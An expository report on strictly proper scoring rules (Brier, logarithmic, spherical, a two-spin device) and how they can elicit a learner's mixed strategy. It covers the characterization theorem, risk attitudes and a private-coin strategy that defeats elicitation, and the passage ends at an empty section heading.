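# Strictly proper scoring rules and the elicitation of a learner's mixed strategy

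## What it means to elicit a mixed strategy

To elicit a mixed strategy is to obtain from a player the probabilities with which they choose each move. One way to do this is with a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster in money or points based on the probability they stated for each possible event and the event that occurred. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, and experimental economists use them to pay people for saying how likely they think an event is. The same rules can pay people for forecasting their own actions. A player who chooses at random between two moves can state the probability of each, make a move, and receive a payment that depends on both the statement and the move.

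### Forecasts and payments for them

A probability forecast assigns a probability to every possible outcome, such as 70% to rain and 30% to dry weather, and the probabilities add up to one. One day's weather can hardly prove such a forecast wrong, since the forecast allowed for both outcomes. But a forecaster's employer can still pay her in a way that rewards careful, honest forecasts. A scoring rule S(q, a) sets her payment for each distribution q she might report and each outcome a that might follow.

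The Brier score, a quadratic rule, equals twice the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in her report. If she believes that the chance of rain is 70%, her expected score is the average of her scores with rain and without it, weighted by 70% and 30%.

| Reported chance of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment, if she believes 70% |
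|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Reporting her true belief earns her more on average than any other report, including those not in the table. Many plausible payment rules lack this property. If the employer paid her the probability she had placed on the actual outcome, an honest report of 70% would earn 0.58 on average and a claim of certainty would earn 0.70, so she would do best to exaggerate.

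Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the forecaster's true distribution is the only report that maximizes the expected score. They trace the general idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists adopted the rules during the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and Leonard Savage made them part of the foundations of subjective probability, the theory that treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief. Whether higher or lower scores are better is a matter of convention. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents scoring as a game in which "You" quote a distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and You try to minimize a penalty. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score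 as a reward, so higher is better, and this report does the same.

In both accounts the forecaster already has a distribution in mind, and the only question is whether she will report it truthfully. This setup is natural for weather because she has no influence over the rain, even if she distorts her report.

### Pure and mixed strategies

Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which a player has good reason to act at random. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show it. Even wins 1 from Odd if the pennies match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they differ.

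A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action, such as showing heads. A mixed strategy, written σ, is a probability distribution over actions from which the player draws the action she takes. A pure strategy is the special case in which one action has probability one. Game theorists usually take the drawing literally. Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook, for example, describes a bidder who rolls a die and bids $100 on a 1 or 2 and $200 on any other roll.

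No pair of pure strategies in matching pennies is stable. If Even always shows heads, Odd does best by always showing tails, but then Even would rather show tails, and the cycle continues. Suppose instead that Odd shows heads with probability p. Even earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by showing heads and 1 − 2p by showing tails. She should always show heads if p is above 1/2 and always show tails if p is below 1/2, so she is willing to mix only when p = 1/2. By the same calculation, Odd is willing to mix only if Even also shows heads half the time. Both players mixing 50/50 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could earn more by changing strategy alone.

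At the equilibrium Even earns zero from heads, tails, or any mixture of the two. Bonanno gives the general result that in a mixed equilibrium a player earns the same from every action she uses with positive probability. Otherwise she could gain by moving probability from the worse action to the better one. So the payoffs give Even no reason of her own to stay at 50/50. The usual reason for staying there is that an opponent who noticed a lean towards heads could exploit it. A player who is indifferent between strategies may respond to a very small payment, which matters to anyone who proposes to pay Even for her report.

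### Why the actions are not enough

An observer sees whether a player shows heads or tails, but not the odds behind the choice. One showing of heads is weak evidence of those odds, since it is only 1.8 times as likely from a player who shows heads 90% of the time as from one who shows it half the time. Repetition helps slowly. Over 100 rounds, a player who sticks to 50/50 will usually show heads between 40 and 60 times, so an observer cannot reliably distinguish her from a player who mixes 55/45. Even this assumes that her odds stay the same in all 100 rounds. A player who is learning changes her odds as results come in, so the early rounds describe a strategy she has since abandoned.

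Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014), in *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, name three things that make repeated play hard to analyze: the strategy is hidden, it differs from subject to subject, and it varies during play. In their experiment, people played repeatedly against a computer that followed its equilibrium mixture. Some of them played a lopsided version of matching pennies whose equilibrium has each side choosing Left two thirds of the time. The researchers used only the subjects' actions to estimate which of a short list of strategies each subject was probably following in each round. They found a good deal of both pure and mixed play. A 50/50 mixture was more common than the equilibrium one, and subjects seldom switched between pure and mixed strategies, though the types of strategy in use shifted over time.

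Such estimates depend, sometimes heavily, on the list of candidate strategies. Romero and Rosokha (2023) give an example in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two analyses used the same experimental data on repeated play but started from different sets of possible strategies. In one, a team estimated that 55% of subjects used tit for tat, a pure strategy that begins with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. In the other, a researcher estimated that 90% used a single type of mixed strategy, semi-grim, which randomises whenever exactly one of the two players cooperated in the previous round.

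Romero and Rosokha therefore asked for the probabilities directly. Their subjects used a slider to set the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round, and the software then drew the moves. Most of the strategies subjects built were mixed, and none was semi-grim. Yet when Romero and Rosokha applied the second researcher's method to the moves from their own experiment, the results showed semi-grim as one of the most popular strategies. This is strong evidence in favor of asking, since the true strategies were recorded and the inference from actions still got them wrong. Over the session, subjects also moved away from mixed strategies and towards three familiar pure ones.

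Asking subjects for a mixed strategy can change how they play. Romero and Rosokha grant that inference from actions has the advantage of not interfering with what subjects do. Shachat and colleagues take this concern further in their review of earlier experiments that required players to state a distribution. In one of these, reported in Shachat's (2002) *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, each player filled a box with 100 cards in any combination of four colours, and a draw from the box determined the action. Across these experiments, some subjects almost always chose pure strategies, others almost always mixed, and others did both, usually in long runs. However, the contents of a box may not show whether the subject was randomising. A subject might ignore the box, flip a coin in her head, and fill the box with a single colour. Another might mix only because the experimenter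 has given her an unfamiliar device that seems to call for it.

In these card and slider designs, what the subject states is her strategy, because the experimenter draws her action from it. Scoring rules are used when the player chooses her own actions and reports her strategy separately. Her report can then differ from how she plays, so the payment has to give her a reason to make them match.

### Who counts as a learner

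In this report, a learner is a person or algorithm that chooses actions and adjusts its choices to the rewards it receives. The definition covers a laboratory subject who plays matching pennies for money, an online algorithm (a program that acts in repeated rounds and updates its probabilities after each result), and a trained model whose training rewarded some outputs over others. Game theorists have long accepted this breadth. Bonanno notes that the players are artificial agents in computer science and ordinary human beings in behavioural game theory.

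Learners differ in what they have to report. An online algorithm usually stores its probabilities in memory, where its owner can read them, so elicitation is mainly useful to outsiders who cannot. A laboratory subject may have only a vague inclination to vary her moves, and she may settle on a percentage only because she is asked for one. A language model computes probabilities over the next piece of text, but a percentage it writes in a sentence is a separate output and may not match how often it would choose each action.

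Here, "the learner" is the party that makes the report, and it reports on its own actions. In papers on online learning, the term often means an algorithm that collects forecasts from several experts, gives more weight to those that have done well, and issues a forecast or decision of its own. In that setting, the experts might misreport and mislead the learner.

### Two claims about the payment

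Suppose that a learner earns v(a) on average when it takes action a, and that an evaluator adds a score for its report. The stake, λ, is the weight of the score relative to those ordinary earnings. A learner that plays σ and reports q can expect

Σ σ(a) v(a) + λ Σ σ(a) S(q, a),

where each sum runs over all the actions. People who propose to score a learner on its stated probabilities usually want two things from this payment, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

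One requirement is that, for a fixed strategy σ, no report earns the learner more in expectation than the truth. The report q appears only in the second sum. Since the ordinary earnings are constant when σ is fixed, the learner faces the forecaster's problem, with its own next action in place of the weather. A strictly proper rule therefore meets this requirement.

The other requirement is that the payment give the learner no reason to prefer one σ to another. Strict properness does not guarantee this, because it only compares reports for one distribution at a time. It does not determine whether an honest report of one distribution pays better than an honest report of another. This does not matter for the weather forecaster, who cannot choose the climate, but a learner can choose σ, which appears in both sums.

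Suppose Even again faces an opponent who mixes 50/50. Her ordinary earnings are zero whatever she does, so only the score distinguishes her strategies. Under the Brier score, an honest report of "always heads" earns 1, while an honest report of 50/50 earns 0.50, so she may well switch to heads every time and say so. An evaluator who wanted to know how she plays when she isn't being scored would then learn only how she plays when she is. A check for lying would not catch this problem, because her report would be accurate.

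Conversely, a flat fee for any report is neutral between strategies but gives the learner no reason to tell the truth.

### The order of the task

Someone who has to obtain a learner's probabilities can take the difficulties one at a time. The first step is to choose a strictly proper rule, because under any other rule a learner may misreport even if its strategy never changes. The second is to apply the rule to a learner whose strategy σ is already settled, where the argument for honesty is simplest and its assumptions about the learner's aims and knowledge are easiest to see. It makes sense only after that to let σ vary and ask how far the payment moves the strategy from what it would otherwise have been.

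The evaluator also needs to know who will see the report, and when. If Even announces an honest 70% heads and Odd hears it before they play, Odd will show tails every time and Even will lose 0.40 a round on average. This gives Even a motive to misreport that is unrelated to the scoring rule. Where the payment or the audience would affect play, the evaluator can separate the report from the play so that the learner cannot profit by adjusting one to suit the other. The evaluator can then compare the stated probabilities with the actions over many rounds, though a gap between them may mean that the report was false, the strategy drifted, or there were too few rounds to tell.

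## Choosing a scoring rule and checking that it is strictly proper

The forecaster who believed 70% did best by saying so under the Brier score. An evaluator needs a rule that works this way for every possible belief or strategy. If a learner's true distribution is σ and it reports q, its expected score is the average of its possible scores, weighted by the true probabilities:

S(q; σ) = Σ σ(a) S(q, a).

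A scoring rule is proper if S(σ; σ) ≥ S(q; σ) for every σ and every q, so no report scores higher than the truth. It is strictly proper if S(σ; σ) > S(q; σ) whenever q differs from σ, so every other report scores lower. *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets* (Waggoner, 2017) uses these definitions, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) calls the strict condition "proper" and the other "weakly proper". Anyone who takes a "proper" rule from a paper should therefore check which condition its author means.

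### Three rules that fail

A constant payment is proper because no report earns more than the truth, but it is useless because false reports earn just as much. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, make the same point about a rule that always pays nothing, which leaves an expert indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Any small motive to misreport, such as a wish to look decisive, would then be enough to make the expert do so.

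Other proper rules elicit only part of the learner's mixed strategy. Suppose the evaluator gives a score of 1 if the learner takes the action to which it gave the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. A learner that shows heads 70% of the time scores 0.7 on average whether it reports a 51%, 70% or 99% probability of heads, so it has no incentive to report more than which side is likelier.

The linear rule, under which the forecaster did best to claim certainty, pays the reported probability q(a) of the action taken. It is not even proper. If the true chance of heads is 0.7 and the learner reports q, it expects

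0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which keeps rising until q reaches 1.0. With more actions the best report is still certainty about the likeliest one. In Neyman's example, a forecaster who believes 70% sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy expects 0.54 from honesty and 0.70 from claiming that sun is certain. A learner with a pure strategy has nothing to gain by lying under this rule, so an evaluator who tried it only on such learners would find nothing wrong with it.

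### Epistemic utility functions

The same definitions apply to a utility function u(q, a), which measures how much the learner values having reported q when action a follows. It is strictly proper if, for every σ, the expected utility Σ σ(a) u(q, a) is highest only at q = σ. A strictly proper utility guarantees an honest report. A strictly proper payment is enough if the learner cares only about the payment and values it in proportion to its size, but people who dislike risk do not value payments that way.

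Philosophers also use scoring rules to evaluate beliefs when no payment is involved. An epistemic utility function measures how good certain degrees of belief are, purely as a matter of knowledge, given how the world turns out. In *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, Pérez Carballo (2023) distinguishes two uses of strict properness. When a score rewards forecasts, strict properness makes reporting one's actual beliefs the best choice. When the score represents what a rational person values in her own beliefs, strict properness makes her "immodest", meaning that she never expects any other set of beliefs to do better than hers.

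Philosophers disagree about why a measure of epistemic value should be strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) summarises an argument by Joyce. If the measure were not strictly proper, someone with certain coherent beliefs would judge some alternative beliefs at least as good as their own, and could rationally switch to them. But Joyce holds that every coherent set of beliefs is the only rational response to some body of evidence, so no such switch can be rational. Hájek has criticised this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. An evaluator doesn't need to settle the dispute, because she is choosing a payment and can choose a strictly proper one whatever the true measure of epistemic value is.

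One of Pérez Carballo's results does affect the evaluator, because strict properness favors honest reports only if everyone uses the same list of outcomes. A forecaster who may choose how finely to divide the outcomes can expect a better Brier score from a coarser forecast. For a learner that shows heads 70% of the time, an honest report on heads and tails scores 0.58 on average, while "heads or tails, 100%" scores 1 for certain. The evaluator should therefore list the actions before she asks for probabilities.

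### The characterization theorem

Every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function, one whose graph curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. The function is G(σ) = S(σ; σ), the expected score of an honest report. The theorem states that a rule is strictly proper if and only if

S(q, a) = G(q) + G'(q)·(e_a − q)

for some strictly convex G. Here e_a is the distribution that puts all probability on action a, G'(q) lists the slopes of G at q in the direction of each action's probability, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". If G has a corner at q, the slopes of any plane that touches it there from below will do. Chen and Kash take the theorem from Gneiting and Raftery, and credit it to McCarthy and Savage. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, cites McCarthy's work of 1956 for the incentive to report honestly, and Neyman cites Savage's of 1971 for the link to convex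 functions. The theorem covers rules whose payments are finite, except that a learner may receive minus infinity for an action to which it gave probability zero.

The useful direction, from a convex function to an honest report, takes a few lines to prove. Average the formula over actions, with the true probabilities σ(a) as weights. The average of the e_a is σ itself, so

S(q; σ) = G(q) + G'(q)·(σ − q).

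The right-hand side is the height at σ of the plane tangent to G at q. Because G is strictly convex, it lies above this plane everywhere except at q. So S(q; σ) is less than G(σ), the expected score for an honest report, whenever q differs from σ.

Waggoner also proves the converse. For any fixed report q, the expected score S(q; σ) is linear in σ. If the rule is proper, G(σ) is the maximum of these linear functions at each σ. G is therefore convex, as any maximum of linear functions is.

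With two actions, the argument can be drawn as a graph of G against p, the probability of heads. For the Brier score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², a curve that falls from 1 at both edges to 0.50 in the middle. The tangent to this curve at 0.9 gives the scores for a report of 0.9. It has height 0.82 and slope 1.6 at that point, so it reaches 0.98 at the right edge, which is the score if heads follows, and −0.62 at the left edge, which is the score if tails follows. If the learner's true probability is 0.7, its expected score from reporting 0.9 is the height of the tangent at 0.7, which is 0.50. An honest report would have an expected score of G(0.7) = 0.58, so the learner loses 0.08 by misreporting, the gap between the curve and the tangent below it.

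The drawing also shows why two of the proper rules are not strictly proper. For a constant payment, G is a flat line, and every tangent coincides with it. For the rule that rewards naming the likelier action, G is a V. The tangent at 0.51 runs along the right-hand side of the V and still touches it at 0.7, so reporting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.7 gives the same expected payment as reporting 0.7.

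### What a misreport costs

The gap between the curve and the tangent is the Bregman divergence between truth and report:

D(σ ‖ q) = G(σ) − G(q) − G'(q)·(σ − q).

The divergence D(σ ‖ q) is the expected score that a learner loses by reporting q when its true distribution is σ. It is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. Neyman also interprets it as the value of new information. If a forecaster believes q and then learns something that moves her to σ, D(σ ‖ q) is what that information is worth to her in expected score.

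Each choice of G gives a different rule and a different penalty for lying. In the table, ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q, the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities.

| Rule | Payment S(q, a) | Honest expected score G(σ) | Expected loss from reporting q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2q(a) − Σ q(b)² | Σ σ(b)² | Σ (σ(b) − q(b))² |
| Logarithmic | ln q(a) | Σ σ(b) ln σ(b) | Σ σ(b) ln(σ(b)/q(b)) |
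| Spherical | q(a)/‖q‖ | ‖σ‖ | ‖σ‖ − Σ σ(b)q(b)/‖q‖ |

The Brier loss is the squared distance between truth and report, which is zero only when they are equal. The logarithmic loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Waggoner shows that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper by using the fact that this divergence is positive whenever the two distributions differ. The spherical loss depends on the angle between truth and report, viewed as vectors. It is zero only when they point the same way, which means they are identical because each one's probabilities sum to one.

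Suppose again that a learner's true probability of heads is 0.7. Its expected payments under the three rules, and under the linear rule for contrast, are as follows.

| Reported chance of heads | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.580 | −0.611 | 0.762 | 0.580 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | −0.765 | 0.729 | 0.660 |
| 1.0 | 0.400 | −∞ | 0.700 | 0.700 |

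The expected scores in the first three columns are highest when the report matches the true probability, but they fall at different rates as the report moves away from it. An error of 0.2 in either direction lowers the expected Brier score by 0.08. Under the logarithmic rule, the reduction is 0.154 if the learner overstates the chance of heads and 0.082 if it understates it. Under the spherical rule, understating causes the larger reduction, 0.054 compared with 0.033. These asymmetries give the learner no reason to misreport. Even if it is unsure of its own probability of heads, its best report under all three rules is its average estimate.

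### Checking an unfamiliar rule

Checking a new rule requires confirming both that G is strictly convex and that the payments for each report lie on the tangent to G at that report. The linear rule meets only the first condition. Its honest expected score is Σ σ(b)², the same as the Brier score's, but it rewards exaggeration. For a report of 0.7, it pays 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails. The line through those two payments has a slope of 0.4, while G has a slope of 0.8 at 0.7, so the line crosses G. At a true probability of 0.6, the line is at 0.54 and G is at 0.52, so a learner with that probability gains by reporting 0.7.

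For two actions there is a quicker test, which *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) derives in the course of explaining a theorem that Schervish proved in 1989. Write S₁(t) for the payment after heads when the learner reports a probability t of heads, and S₀(t) for the payment after tails. If honesty is best, a learner whose true probability is t cannot gain from a slight change of report, so t S₁'(t) + (1 − t) S₀'(t) = 0. Rearranging gives

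S₁'(t)/(1 − t) = −S₀'(t)/t.

Suppose a learner reports probability t for an event, and a smooth rule pays S₁(t) if the event happens and S₀(t) if it doesn't. The rule is strictly proper if S₁′(t)/(1 − t) and −S₀′(t)/t are equal for every t between 0 and 1 and their common value, m(t), is always positive. If the learner's true probability is p, the expected payment changes with the report at the rate m(t)(p − t), so it rises until the report reaches p and falls afterwards. For the Brier score, with squared errors summed over both outcomes, both expressions equal 4. For the logarithmic rule, both equal 1/(t(1 − t)). For the linear rule, the first is 1/(1 − t) and the second is 1/t, which agree only at t = 1/2.

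### Safe and unsafe changes

An evaluator can multiply a strictly proper rule by any positive number k and add any constant c. The expected payment becomes k S(q; σ) + c, which ranks the reports as before. She might add 1 to the Brier score so that nobody owes money, then multiply by $5 to pay between $0 and $10. Published versions of the Brier score differ by the same kinds of changes. Neyman's version is the one used here minus 1, and the version in *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) is half of Neyman's.

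The added amount may depend on the action, as it does in Chen and Kash's general forms of the quadratic and logarithmic rules. For example, a $2 bonus whenever the learner shows heads does not change its best report as long as its strategy is fixed, but it does give the learner a reason to show heads more often.

Multiplying a score by an amount that depends on the action can make it no longer strictly proper. If the evaluator doubles the Brier score whenever the action is heads, a learner with a 70% chance of playing heads does best to report 82%, because the doubling gives heads twice the weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinstein found the same problem in epistemic utility theory. He argued that the importance of a belief can depend on how the world turns out, and showed that weighting a measure this way makes it no longer strictly proper.

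Bonuses and prizes usually make a proper score improper too. MacKay points out that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper, so a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to her score. Suppose an evaluator pays a prize for any Brier score above 0.9, and a forecaster believes heads has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she scores at most 0.82 and can never win. If she reports 80%, she scores 0.92 whenever heads follows, so she expects to win 70% of the time. MacKay describes his own lapse in a football forecasting tournament at York's mathematics department. He was leading with a few games to go, and he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to make sure he could not lose. Players just behind the leader have the opposite motive and may gamble on bold forecasts.

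### The two-spin device

Formulas with squares and logarithms take time to explain, and a respondent who does not follow them has to trust that honest reporting is best. A spinner can demonstrate the argument physically. The learner divides a dial into a heads sector and a tails sector, in proportion to the probabilities it reports, and then takes its action. If it wins a prize when a single spin lands on the action taken, its chance of winning is q(a), the probability it reported for that action. This is the linear rule again, so the learner does best by giving the whole dial to one sector.

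Now let the learner spin twice and win if either spin lands on the action it took. It loses only when both spins miss. If the true probability of heads is p and the heads sector covers a fraction q of the dial, the chance of losing is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the chance of losing is smallest when q = p. With p = 0.7, a dial set at the true 70% loses 21% of the time, a dial set at 50% or 90% loses 25%, and a dial set at 100% loses 30%. The chance of winning is (1 + B)/2, where B is the Brier score, so the device is equivalent to the Brier score. Because the reward is a chance at a single prize, the device also suits respondents who dislike risk.

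The device's scoring rule is not strictly proper when there are three or more actions. The chance of winning after action a is 1 − (1 − q(a))², which depends only on the probability reported for that action. With two actions, that probability determines the other, but with three or more it leaves the split among the rest open. Neyman notes that for three or more actions, the logarithmic rule, up to scaling and added constants, is the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability reported for the action taken. If a learner's true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, reporting them honestly wins 60% of the time, but reporting about 61%, 36% and 3% wins slightly more than 61% of the time.

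Fitzgerald, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a fix in which the learner still spins twice, but gains 1 for each spin that lands on the action it took and loses 1 if the two spins match each other. Its expected score is 2q(a) − Σ q(b)², which is exactly the Brier score for any number of actions. Fitzgerald also explains why the learner does best by reporting honestly. Widening one action's sector by a small amount δ raises the expected number of correct spins by 2δ times that action's true probability, and raises the chance of a match by 2δ times its reported probability. These effects balance when the two probabilities are equal.

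### Choosing between strictly proper rules

Since every rule on the shortlist rewards honesty, the choice turns on other features.

| Rule | Range of payments | Where small misreports cost most | What a respondent must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −1 to 1 | Equally everywhere | Squares of all the reported probabilities |
| Logarithmic | No lower limit; at most 0 | Near 0 and 1 | One logarithm |
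| Spherical | 0 to 1 | Near 50/50 | Squares, a square root and a division |
| Two spins (two actions only) | A prize or nothing | Equally everywhere | A spinner |

The third column follows from the curvature of G. MacKay shows that a small misreport lowers the expected score by about half the curvature at the true probability, times the square of the error. Comparing the size of this loss across rules would be misleading, since the evaluator can scale any rule up or down, but she can compare how it varies with the true probability under each rule. With two actions, the loss from a small error under the Brier score is the same at 90% as at 50%. Under the logarithmic rule it is 2.8 times as large at 90%, and under the spherical rule about half as large. MacKay suggests the spherical rule for finely balanced cases, such as telling slightly biased coins apart, so it might suit an evaluator who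 needs to know whether a player of matching pennies is at 50/50 or slightly to one side.

The logarithmic rule is the natural choice when rare actions matter. If a learner takes a harmful action once in a thousand rounds and reports that it never does, the misreport worsens its expected Brier score by only two millionths of a point, but makes its expected logarithmic score minus infinity. This severity is also the rule's main drawback, because no evaluator can impose an infinite penalty, and a learner that reports zero for an action it almost never takes may have just rounded. Capping the penalty does not help, because the learner then scores better by reporting zero for any action whose honest penalty would exceed the cap. It is safer to forbid reports of zero, as MacKay recommends for a rule of this kind. Bounded penalties also matter when an evaluator uses the score to train a model, since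 one very large penalty can outweigh many ordinary ones.

MacKay also describes a strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes differently, for an event such as an earthquake. A forecaster who reports a probability q earns 1 − q, plus ln q (a negative amount) if the earthquake happens. If she correctly reports a probability below one in a million, she almost always earns nearly the full payment of 1. Reporting one in ten instead would reduce that payment by about a tenth, but in an earthquake she would lose ln 10 rather than more than ln 1,000,000. An evaluator could use the same rule to ask a learner about an action that it should hardly ever take.

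With more than two actions, the Brier score can rank reports in a way that looks unfair. In one of MacKay's examples, a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning, 30% of a draw and 20% of losing, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The team wins. The second forecaster put more probability on what happened, but the first gets the better Brier score, 0.62 against 0.595, because she spread the remainder more evenly. The logarithmic rule reverses this ranking. Both forecasters still do best under the Brier score by being honest, but its ranking may be hard to defend to the one who loses.

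Finally, some learners must work out their own probabilities. Under every proper rule, it is best for them to report what they conclude, but *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) shows that rules differ in how well they reward the work. In its model, a coin has an unknown bias, and a predictor may flip it as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip, before she forecasts the next toss. She keeps flipping only while the expected gain from another flip covers its cost. This gain is the expected Bregman divergence between her belief after the flip and her belief before it. An evaluator can scale up the payment to encourage more effort, but this also raises the stake λ. The model applies to a laboratory subject who has never thought about her odds. If the learner is an algorithm that can read its probabilities from memory, the evaluator can ignore effort and choose a rule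 on the other grounds.

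## Applying the rule to a strategy that is already fixed

Suppose a learner has settled on a mixed strategy σ and an evaluator has chosen a strictly proper rule. The learner reports q, draws an action a from σ, and receives its ordinary earnings v(a) plus λ times the score S(q, a). Because σ is fixed, the learner's report affects only its expected score, which is highest when q = σ. Reporting σ instead of a different q raises the learner's expected total by λ times the Bregman divergence between the two.

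The evaluator doesn't need to know what the learner earns from its actions, or whether σ is a sensible way to play. A learner that mixes badly, or out of habit, still does best to report how it mixes. Any positive stake is enough to make honest reporting optimal, though a tiny stake gives the learner little incentive.

Suppose a learner with three actions and σ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) considers exaggerating the probability of its most likely action by reporting (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Its Brier scores would be as follows.

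| Action | True probability | Score after honest report | Score after false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.14 | −0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Expected score | | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The false report scores higher than the truthful one whenever the learner takes action A, which happens in 60% of rounds. But it scores much lower when the learner takes action B, so on average it does worse by 0.08 per round. This loss equals the squared distance between the reported and actual distributions, 0.2² + 0.2² + 0².

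Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) proved the same result in *Predicting Own Action* for workers who forecast their own behaviour. In their example, a worker forecasts for a client whether she will take a photograph tomorrow by day or by night. She plans to go by day if it is sunny, go by night if it rains, and flip a coin if it is cloudy. She puts the chance of sun at 70%, cloud at 20% and rain at 10%, so she will go by day with probability 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. If she is committed to this plan, declaring 80% earns her more in expectation than declaring anything else. Most of the uncertainty comes from the weather rather than the coin, but the argument treats both alike because only the probabilities of her actions affect her expected score.

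### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on five premises: the score does not influence σ, the learner knows σ, the learner reports before its action is determined, the learner values the score in proportion to its size, and nobody else acts on the report.

If the score influences the learner's strategy σ, the learner may still report σ honestly, but the scoring will have helped create it.

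A learner that doesn't know σ will report what it believes σ to be. If it believes that it plays (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) when it plays (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the mistake lowers its expected score by 0.02 a round, which it could easily fail to notice when scores vary by a whole point. Assuming that the learner knows σ is similar to Oka and colleagues' assumption that the worker's weather forecast is correct. The payment can make a learner report honestly what it believes its odds are, but whether a person or a language model knows those odds is an empirical question.

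The fourth premise concerns attitudes to risk. Healy (2026) points out in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides for experimental economists, that a proper rule guarantees honest reports from people who are risk-neutral and maximize expected utility. Other people may distort their reports. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts Winkler and Murphy's 1970 finding that, under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse forecaster reports something close to the uniform distribution and a risk-seeking one reports a very sharp distribution. The distortion can be moderate. Suppose the evaluator pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars after heads and 1 − q² after tails, where q is the reported chance of heads, and the learner's utility is the square root of the amount it receives. Its best report is about 65% if its true chance of heads is 70%, and about 83% if the true chance is 90%. The two-spin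 device pays in chances at a single prize, which removes this motive to misreport for anyone who values a chance of the prize in proportion to its probability.

If someone else acts on the report, as Odd did on hearing Even's, the learner's ordinary earnings depend on q as well as on σ. A lie may then raise those earnings by more than it lowers the learner's score.

### The private coin

A learner can violate the timing premise without lying or changing how often it takes each action. Suppose a learner shows heads half the time and tails half the time. An honest report of 50/50 gets a Brier score of 0.50. Now suppose it privately flips a fair coin before each report, reports a probability of 1 for the side that landed, and then shows that side. It now scores 1 in every round, while an observer still sees heads about half the time.

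The learner's reports are true, because its next action is certain once it has seen the coin. The rule rewards reporting the probability of that action given all the information the learner has. *Calibeating* (2022) states the principle for a sequence of actions: the expected Brier score is best when each forecast equals the true probability of the next action given the actions so far. Here the probability is also conditioned on the coin, which the learner sees before it reports.

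Switching to another scoring rule would not help. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, show that extra information never lowers a forecaster's expected score under a strictly proper rule, and raises it whenever the information might change her forecast. This follows from the convexity of G. Suppose a private signal z has probability w(z) and leads the learner to play σ_z, so that σ is the weighted average of these strategies. Honest reports made after the signal earn

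Σ w(z) G(σ_z) ≥ G(σ),

with equality only if the signal makes no difference to play. The learner with σ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) can raise its expected Brier score from 0.46 to 1 by settling its action in advance. Settling part of it also pays. A learner that uses its coin to choose between playing 80% heads and playing 20% heads, and reports whichever it has chosen, earns 0.68 on average instead of 0.50.

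In weather forecasting this would be a mark of skill, since a forecaster who can tell which days will be wet deserves a better score than one who gives the same average chance of rain every day. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that strictly proper scores reward this ability, called resolution, as well as reliability, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies that follow. Unlike the forecaster, the learner with a private coin creates the event it predicts. It does perfectly on both measures, so comparing its stated probabilities with its actions would not expose it.

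The evaluator learns only what she could have learned by counting the learner's actions. Suppose the learner shows heads in 47 rounds out of 100. It will have reported "heads, 100%" 47 times and "heads, 0%" 53 times, for an average of 47%. When every report puts all its probability on the action that follows, the average report equals the observed frequency of each action. Like that frequency, the average is subject to chance and doesn't reveal any change in the learner's odds along the way. The evaluator would have learned the true probability of heads, 50%, in the first round if the learner had reported honestly before flipping its coin.

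### Putting the report before the draw

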